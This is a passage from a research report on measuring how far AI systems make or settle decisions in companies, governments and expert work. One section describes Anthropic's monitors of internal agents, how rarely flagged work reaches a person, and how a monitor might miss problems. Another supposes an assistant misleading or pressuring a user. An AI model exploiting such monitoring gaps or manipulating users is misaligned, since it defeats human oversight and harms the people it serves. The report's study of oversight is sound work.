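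A high AI share of code doesn't show that people are writing less of it. The prospectus also reports that engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At exactly 45 times the volume, if people wrote 10% of the code, each engineer was writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. That seems unlikely, but the share alone can't rule it out. Like the AI-written share of press releases, the share of code also reflects who typed the text more than who made the decisions.

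### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure who is in charge of the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, running from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

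IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July staff records, including documents and Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance assigned the automation level.

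The model under assessment also did the research and the grading. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Claude might credit itself with work that an engineer planned but never wrote down, or it might miss AI work that left no message behind. A company could check this with little effort by asking staff to rate a random sample of the same tasks and publishing how often they agreed with the model. Anthropic has said it will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', and those evaluators could do the rating instead.

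The jump from under 1% to 26% may also be partly due to the scale. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 in one step, when engineers become willing to hand over most of it, so a modest gain in reliability could move many tasks in a few months. By August about two-thirds of the work was at AL3, and the next jump could be as steep. AL4 also requires a supervisor without specifying how careful the supervision must be. The index would rate a task the same whether the supervisor checked every result or glanced at a few.

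Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, changes the original wording by saying that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work. A reader could think the 90% is separate from the 26% that Claude drives, when it includes that 26%.

In November, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The assessment measured speed, not who leads, but according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants and did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. That fits the absence of AL5 work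 in the index. METR had access to unreleased results and staff interviews, but Anthropic could censor confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned readers that they would have to trust its judgement more than usual.

### What AI agents do and spend

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a person.

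The block rate resembles an override rate, the fraction of AI recommendations that a human reviewer changes or rejects, but here the reviewer is another machine. A low block rate could mean that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor is missing problems. The share of cases that reach a person is a better indicator of human influence, and only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts did.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees were directing worked six times as many hours as the employees did. These are hours of computing and tool use, which may not produce anything useful. Anthropic's internal study also found that agents spend about 80% of a session waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. This share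 would be worth tracking, because a sharp fall would most likely mean that people were answering faster or that agents were no longer asking.

People could not read everything the agents produced. Anthropic estimated that some teams could need more than half the working week to read all the output of their interactive sessions, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian summary of the study.

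Kulveit and colleagues' list includes the money that AI systems spend without supervision, which is much harder to find. Companies know how much they pay for AI, but few can say how much their AI systems spend, because a supplier's invoice looks the same whether a person or an agent chose the goods. A company could produce the figure by giving each agent its own account and reporting how much was spent without anyone's prior approval.

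### Whether human review keeps up

The best evidence on effective human review at work comes from one anonymous software company. Its chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month.

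The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

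| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that nobody looked at had risen ninefold, although people were commenting on more changes than before. A reviewer who looked only at people's effort would have seen an improvement. The company's chosen measure, the count of successful merges, did not show either increase.

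Comparing AI-written changes with the rest would not have revealed the problem either. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. By then the pressure on reviewers affected all the code.

It is harder to say whether the company lost anything. The share of changes it reversed did not rise, and developers were not rushing to fix AI-written code soon after merging it, so automated review may have been good enough. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and short-term, and would miss bugs and code that is hard to maintain. Approval without comment is also weak evidence of neglect, since an experienced colleague may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. The company was unusually keen on AI and had no limit on its tool budgets, so others may be adopting it more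 slowly.

Studies of open-source code show how much measured review rates depend on the sample. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large dataset from GitHub, the code-hosting site, got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a much smaller problem in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people may have produced it. The review rate among "fleet operators", a separate group, fell below 30%, but it had been only about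 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

### A compulsory count: the EU's moderation database

All the company figures above are voluntary, and each company chose its own definitions. The European Union requires a count of one kind of decision. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons, and larger platforms must also send these statements to a public database. According to the European Commission, the platform must cite in each statement the law or term of service that the content broke and disclose whether it made the decision by automated means.

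A copy of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* from early September 2026 held 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 active platforms. This is about 21 million decisions a day, of which platforms labelled 43%, or about 9 million, as fully automated. Checking those 9 million at one minute each would take around 22,000 people working seven-hour days. No platform could go back to doing this by hand, but few users would want it to, since much of the work is routine.

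The 43% is an average across very different platforms. Marketplaces dominate the database, and *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent site that regroups the data, reports that Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. At 300 million a month, Google Shopping alone would account for nearly half of all the statements. If it changed how it labelled those removals, the European average could move by many points without any change on the networks where people discuss politics. The site advises users to select a platform before adding up the data.

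The count also leaves out decisions that restrict nothing, such as ordinary ranking, which generates no statement. Yet a recommendation system that shows a post to ten people instead of ten million may affect its author more than removing the post would. The platforms also apply the labels themselves, so outside reviewers would need to see how a sample of decisions was made, including those that a moderator approved in a second or two.

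Still, a ministry or a bank could adopt the same design. The law defines which decisions to count, every platform must report them in the same form, and the records are public. The Act also requires platforms to publish periodic reports on how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. Together, the records and reports would show how much a platform had automated and whether users could get a decision changed.

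### Weighting decisions by count or by value

The database counts removing a duplicate shoe advertisement and closing a journalist's account as one decision each. Any measure of AI's share of decisions needs a rule for counting decisions that differ this much in importance, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the data do.

A hypothetical company makes 100 purchases in a month for a total of $1 million. An AI agent makes 99 of them, which together cost $100,000, and a manager makes the other, a $900,000 contract for a warehouse system. AI's decision share is 99% by count and 10% by value. Both figures are correct, so the company might report the higher one to impress investors or the lower one to reassure a regulator.

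Weighting decisions by value is the better way to measure who controls the company's money. This measure is also harder to inflate by splitting orders, since ten orders of $100 count the same as one of $1,000. But it can hide a loss of human influence over the large decision. If the agent drew up the shortlist of warehouse systems and the manager took the first name on it, the manager's choice would be mostly a formality, yet it would still count as a 90% human share. The small orders might also matter if they tied the company to a supplier it could not easily leave.

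Counting decisions is better than weighting them by money for showing how often people are affected by a decision that no person made. In a benefits office, weighting by money would treat a claimant's $80 a week as less important than an office furniture contract, although losing the $80 could leave her unable to pay the rent. It is more useful there to weight decisions by how many people they affect and how badly a mistake would hurt them.

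## Measuring AI's share of government decisions

Governments already count many of their decisions. Benefits agencies publish how many claims they grant and refuse, interior ministries do the same for visas, and tax authorities know how many returns they assess. A reviewer calculating AI's share of each of these types of decision would therefore have the total, but not the number that AI systems made or in practice settled.

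How much an outsider can see depends on the kind of decision. Benefits, visa and tax cases are the most visible, because each produces a file and usually a letter to someone who can appeal. Policing is harder to follow, since a police force records an arrest but may not record that software sent the officers to that street. For bills, the text is public, but only the people who prepared it know how much of it AI wrote.

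Security decisions are the least visible. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that AI has no comparable verification method. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each human target marked by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. An outsider could not settle that disagreement without the army's logs.

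### Three public registers

The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States each publish a list of the algorithms or AI systems their public bodies use. Each entry covers one system or use, regardless of how many decisions it affects, so none of the lists shows what share of government decisions these systems affect.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest count found | 1,450 (June 2026) | 136 (August 2026) | 3,611 (for 2025) |
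| Field for the human role | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Field for the number of decisions | No | Yes | No |
| Field for the override rate | No | No | No |

The Dutch Algorithm Register includes ordinary rule-based software as well as AI. Its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Public bodies had classed 41 as high-risk AI systems and about 650 more as "impactful". In one entry, a municipality describes cameras that read number plates at the edge of a pedestrian zone. An algorithm checks whether each vehicle may enter and passes on a picture for enforcement only if it may not. This implies that the algorithm alone decides about every driver it lets through, but the entry does not show how many drivers that is.

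The register's coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions by June, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any, though they probably use some algorithms. When the register held about 1,000 entries, the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing, according to PrivacyWeb's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. Almost every entry lacked a fundamental rights assessment. Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that public bodies had published only 2% of impactful algorithms in the register's first two years, but that figure depends on a guess about the number of unregistered algorithms.

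The Dutch Ministry of Finance planned to register tax and customs algorithms in 2025 and benefits agency algorithms in 2026, with a separate category for exempt algorithms. The benefits agency is especially important because a risk-scoring algorithm contributed to the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the government in 2021.

British bodies publish far fewer entries but must describe each one more fully. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Bodies must describe how staff review the output, how often they use the tool and how people can appeal. The guidance includes an invented example of a school-admissions tool that makes about 3,000 allocations a year, where the council counts how many allocations staff override. A reviewer could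 use that figure, but real bodies do not have to publish it.

The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 they had published only "a relative handful" of records, according to a parliamentary committee report described in Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025). Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 a few months later. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a private group's collection, contains 136 from 73 bodies. The count more than doubled in a little over a year, but mostly because departments were publishing overdue records. The records also cover very different tools. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*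 page lists a mortgage calculator alongside a tool that scores the fraud risk of people applying for welfare advances.

### What the US inventory counts

The US inventory is the largest of the three, and its growth is the hardest to interpret. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses to 3,611. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, apparently because it started from a later and fuller version of the 2024 list, with an implied total of about 2,130 uses. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a spokeswoman's statement that the agency had changed its reporting and not its use of AI. Without NASA, the rise on Brookings' figures would be about 51%. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses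 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets the questions that US federal agencies answer about their AI use. It does not require them to report how many decisions a system affects or how often staff reject its output. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report. Agencies can report common uses in bulk, including "generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials". An agency that drafted one newsletter with AI and an agency that drafted all its policy briefings that way could therefore make the same entry.

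The inventory's "high-impact" label comes closest to identifying who decides. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. In 2025 the test became whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had dropped the risk label from 32 of them, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. Agencies also reported deciding that 110 uses normally presumed to be high-impact were not.

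Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to say whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. This matters for measurement as well as regulation, because an agency whose officials approved every AI recommendation could argue that the principal basis was the officials' judgement, and so remove the system from the list that draws the most scrutiny.

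For deployed high-impact uses, agencies must also report on testing, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of these entries lacked some of the required information. GAO, Congress's audit office, had already told 15 of the 23 agencies it reviewed to complete their inventories.

### When the law calls a decision automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then there must be safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. German law, for instance, allows authorities to issue fully automatic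 decisions only where an official would have had no discretion.

Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a human signature is not enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score of how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court rejected this argument because Article 22 would then not apply to SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

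The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This brings the legal test closer to the idea of a decision that AI settles in practice. If a benefits office nearly always followed a fraud score, the score could count as the decision even though an official signed the letter. The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be, so a reviewer would need evidence of what officials actually do.

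Article 22 is still a poor source of statistics. It doesn't require anyone to publish an annual count of automated decisions, and it doesn't cover criminal investigations, which fall under a separate directive. It protects individuals, so it doesn't address whether AI drafted a law. National definitions also change. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old wording with a test of "meaningful human involvement" and allowed more automated decisions, so a count of unlawful ones could fall without any change in how departments work.

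### Overrides, time and scope of authority

Tracking trends in override rates, time to decide and the scope of the AI's authority, as Boudreaux suggests, would show more than a register does. He told RAND that his team is developing "agency audits" of how new AI models affect human decision-making. But RAND has not published values for any of these measures, so the available evidence comes from studies of older and simpler software.

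Most published override rates are low. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that job-centre clerks changed the software's classification of an unemployed person in about 0.6% of cases. The New York Times found in 2024 that Spanish police accepted the risk score for victims of domestic violence about 95% of the time. By contrast, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, the effect on bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits.

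A low override rate is ambiguous, like the low block rate for Anthropic's agents. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which nearly 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. A high rate is also ambiguous, because judges who override a risk score may know something it leaves out or may dislike being told what to do.

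Time per decision helps to separate these explanations. Case-management systems usually log when someone opens and closes a file, so a ministry could produce the figure cheaply. But the average can mislead. If an official spends 10 seconds on each of 90 files and an hour on each of 10 others, her average is just over six minutes, even though she barely looked at 90% of the cases. A more useful measure would be the share of files that officials approved in less time than it takes to read them. Officials who know about the measure could still defeat it by leaving files open while they do something else.

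Scope of authority means which decisions a system may make and which outcomes it may choose. Canada's immigration department has used software to approve the eligibility of straightforward visitor visa applications while leaving refusals to officers. Officers could come to treat applications that the software did not approve as suspect, but an override rate for refusals would still look reassuring because the software never refuses anyone. A reviewer would need to record which outcomes the software may choose separately from how many cases it handles, and note when a ministry expands either.

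### Planting errors to test human review

A hypothetical benefits ministry has two offices that each receive 10,000 AI recommendations a year. Officials in each office override 200 of them, or 2%. To interpret this rate, the ministry adds 100 test cases to each office's work. Experts have prepared these cases so that the AI's recommendation is definitely wrong, and the officials do not know which cases they are.

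| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides of real cases | 200 | 200 |
| Planted errors that officials caught, out of 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Estimated real errors by the AI | 222 | 1,000 |
| Estimated real errors that officials missed | 22 | 800 |

If Office A's officials catch 90% of planted errors, and each of their 200 overrides corrected a real error, the AI made about 200 ÷ 0.9 = 222 errors. For Office B, where officials catch 20%, the same calculation gives 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 errors. The two offices have the same override rate, but Office A has an accurate system and attentive staff, while Office B's system is wrong in a tenth of cases and its officials miss most of the errors.

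With only 100 planted cases, the estimates are rough. If officials catch 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%, which puts the number of real errors in Office B between about 700 and 1,500. This is precise enough to distinguish the two offices but not to detect a small decline from one year to the next. The ministry would also need to plant some correct recommendations, since an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

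The hardest part is making the planted errors resemble real ones. If planted errors, such as a claimant born in 1890, are more obvious than the AI's own, officials will catch nearly all of them and the ministry will underestimate how many real errors get through. The ministry would have to update the cases as the AI's errors changed, and keep invented claimants separate from real payments. Officials who knew the test was running would probably be more careful, which would improve the service but make the measurement less typical of normal work.

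Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags and checking whether the screeners notice them. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

A software fault accidentally created a version of the test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county government uses an algorithm to score calls reporting possible child abuse and staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, the system showed staff some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These staff had other information about the family and still relied on their own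 judgement. Staff who see only a score would be less likely to catch such errors.

### Announcements of AI ministers and AI-drafted law

The best-known claims about AI in government are difficult to translate into a decision share. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella, which would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legally a person still held the post. Diella's influence would depend on how many tenders the software decided and whether anyone could overrule it, which can't be inferred from its title.

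The United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, which newspapers described as a plan for AI to write laws. The government announced that AI would track the effects of legislation, suggest updates and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. That figure is an expected time saving and doesn't measure how much of the text AI would write. The country's leaders still have to approve its laws, but if the software selects which laws come up for amendment, it has some control over the agenda even if people write every word.

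Official records can fail to show AI's part in a government decision. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. According to the Associated Press, he presented it unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. The councillor chose the subject, but ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and free water if the city missed it. The council's minutes would have shown an ordinary bill with a human sponsor. The public knows about ChatGPT's part only because the councillor disclosed it afterwards.

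American evidence about drafting is also incomplete. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a plan to use an AI tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A White House spokesman responded that nobody had approved a single plan. The inventory can't be used to determine how far the plan went, because Brookings found that it leaves out AI deployed through DOGE.

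The inventory does confirm other political uses. FedScoop reports that a division of the health department uses AI to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. The tool may never decide a grant by itself, but it influences which grants officials look at again. A reviewer would want to know how many grants the tool flagged, and how often officials left a flagged grant alone or questioned an unflagged one.

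### Legislative complexity as a proxy

Kulveit and colleagues' list also includes the complexity of legislation, but laws were growing more complex well before AI could draft them. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) found that federal legislation in the United States and Germany grew substantially from 1994 to 2018, both in length and in the number of links between its provisions. A reviewer who found the same trend after ChatGPT appeared could not attribute it to AI without estimating how much the law would have grown anyway.

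Volume is also easy to inflate for other reasons. In 2015 an Italian senator used software to generate about 82 million amendments to obstruct a constitutional reform. AI might help ministries write longer laws, or help them find and remove contradictory provisions, and citizens might use it to understand rules that once required a lawyer. Shorter law isn't always easier for people to follow, since a one-page act that lets an agency set all the rules later would score well on simplicity.

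A better measure would compare the length of a bill with the time legislators have to read it. If a parliament publishes a 1,000-page bill two days before the vote, a member who takes three minutes a page needs 50 hours and cannot finish. The measure would show whether members could have read the bill, but not whether they did or whether they relied on an AI summary that left out an important clause.

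## Measuring loss of human expertise and independent judgement

In the 2000s the United States set out to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials inside them, code-named Fogbank. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that solving the problem had cost about $69 million. The government lost this expertise because it had gone some years without needing these people, not because machines had taken their jobs.

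Planting errors among an AI system's recommendations would show whether officials notice when the system is wrong. It would show much less about whether they could do the work without the system. Both abilities affect reversibility, because people cannot take back a function they no longer know how to perform, and they will see little reason to take it back if they cannot tell that it is going wrong.

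### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken the skills of experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and for a trial they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the skill they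 appeared to lose was well established.

The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose in those months, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The Polish researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not rule out that doctors were rushing. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which might partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

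After the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it and 22.4% when not, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. Comparing only the later examinations with and without AI would suggest that the software improved detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already grown used to it.

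A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences in patients.

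The difference between the two studies' designs may explain their results. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention. For a reviewer, the Polish design resembles a sudden outage, and the Norwegian one resembles permanently giving up the software. The Norwegian result is tentative, however. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. That group's first and last periods were also about 17 months apart, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss.

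Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, object to the term "deskilling" and prefer "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on the software to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and judging what she finds. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs if the software is absent or misleading. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of routine work with the AI off. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects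 are.

### Learning with AI assistance

People who are still learning a skill may never acquire it, which is a different loss from letting an old skill lapse. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the output people produce with AI from the change in what they can do without it:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Testers have to compare a person's unaided ability before and after a period of using AI. They have to remove the tool, wait a while before the second test, and include unfamiliar problems. AI companies' usage data cover only the output people produce with AI and don't measure their unaided ability, so even millions of conversations cannot show whether users are becoming more capable.

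Controlled experiments can measure loss of expertise on a small scale, and Fan collects a number of them. In one by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than those without AI, then 17% worse in an exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. Shen and Tamkin asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who coded by hand, and did not finish significantly faster.

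Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised their 211 participants' scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it write text for them did not. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

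*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 55 programming students, 29 of whom had AI help. On one task, the aided students worked for about 6 minutes on average, compared with 11 for the rest. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the aided students and 85% of the unaided ones could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted. Two days later, 41% of the aided students could not recall any part of a line, compared with 4% of the others. Someone who remembers nothing of their own code has to relearn it when it breaks. However, the sample is small, and recalling a line is only a rough sign of understanding a program.

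The method of testing can reverse the apparent result. Fan cites data on 3.2 million interactions from an online learning platform, where students' supervised scores fell after ChatGPT appeared while their unsupervised scores rose. An education ministry that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have reported progress. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles with AI help than they did after it was removed. Once it was removed, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

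Supervised tests seem able to distinguish learners who use AI alongside practice from those who use it in place of practice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website with no enforced limit on AI, and checked which of them qualified for in-person contests that ban it. Two programmers could submit equally good work online even if only one had acquired the skill. The pattern of who qualified was consistent with the contests admitting the first group of learners and excluding the second.

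Fan warns that this evidence does not support claims about whole populations, because the experiments are small and the large datasets do not measure the outcome. A review would start to fill that gap if it tested samples of people every year while they worked without AI.

### Accepting answers without checking them

People can also have a skill and not use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles. Some groups also got an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. When the assistant was right, people with access to it scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone. When it was wrong, they scored about 15 points lower. Some of them must therefore have adopted wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

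Training people to be sceptical may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which incorrect AI advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The review also covers reading experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Asking people whether they feel in control would be cheaper, but the answers would be hard to trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants most often reported feeling more capable, and those who did rarely cut back after the AI made a mistake. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She wrote it herself and kept using the chatbot. That may have been reasonable, since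 she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. But an opinion survey would record her as empowered whether or not she could have managed alone.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of conversations with Claude, sets out to measure situational disempowerment, a narrower concept than gradual disempowerment. Under the study's definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Two of the study's four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

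The researchers give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above the wildlife she cares about. If she is short of time, it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. In the last case she keeps all her skills, so no test of ability would detect the problem. The definition concerns what happens to people, so it complements the skill studies but does not replace them.

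The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of disempowerment that a conversation creates. They took 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, separately for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment worse, such as the user's vulnerability or dependence on the assistant.

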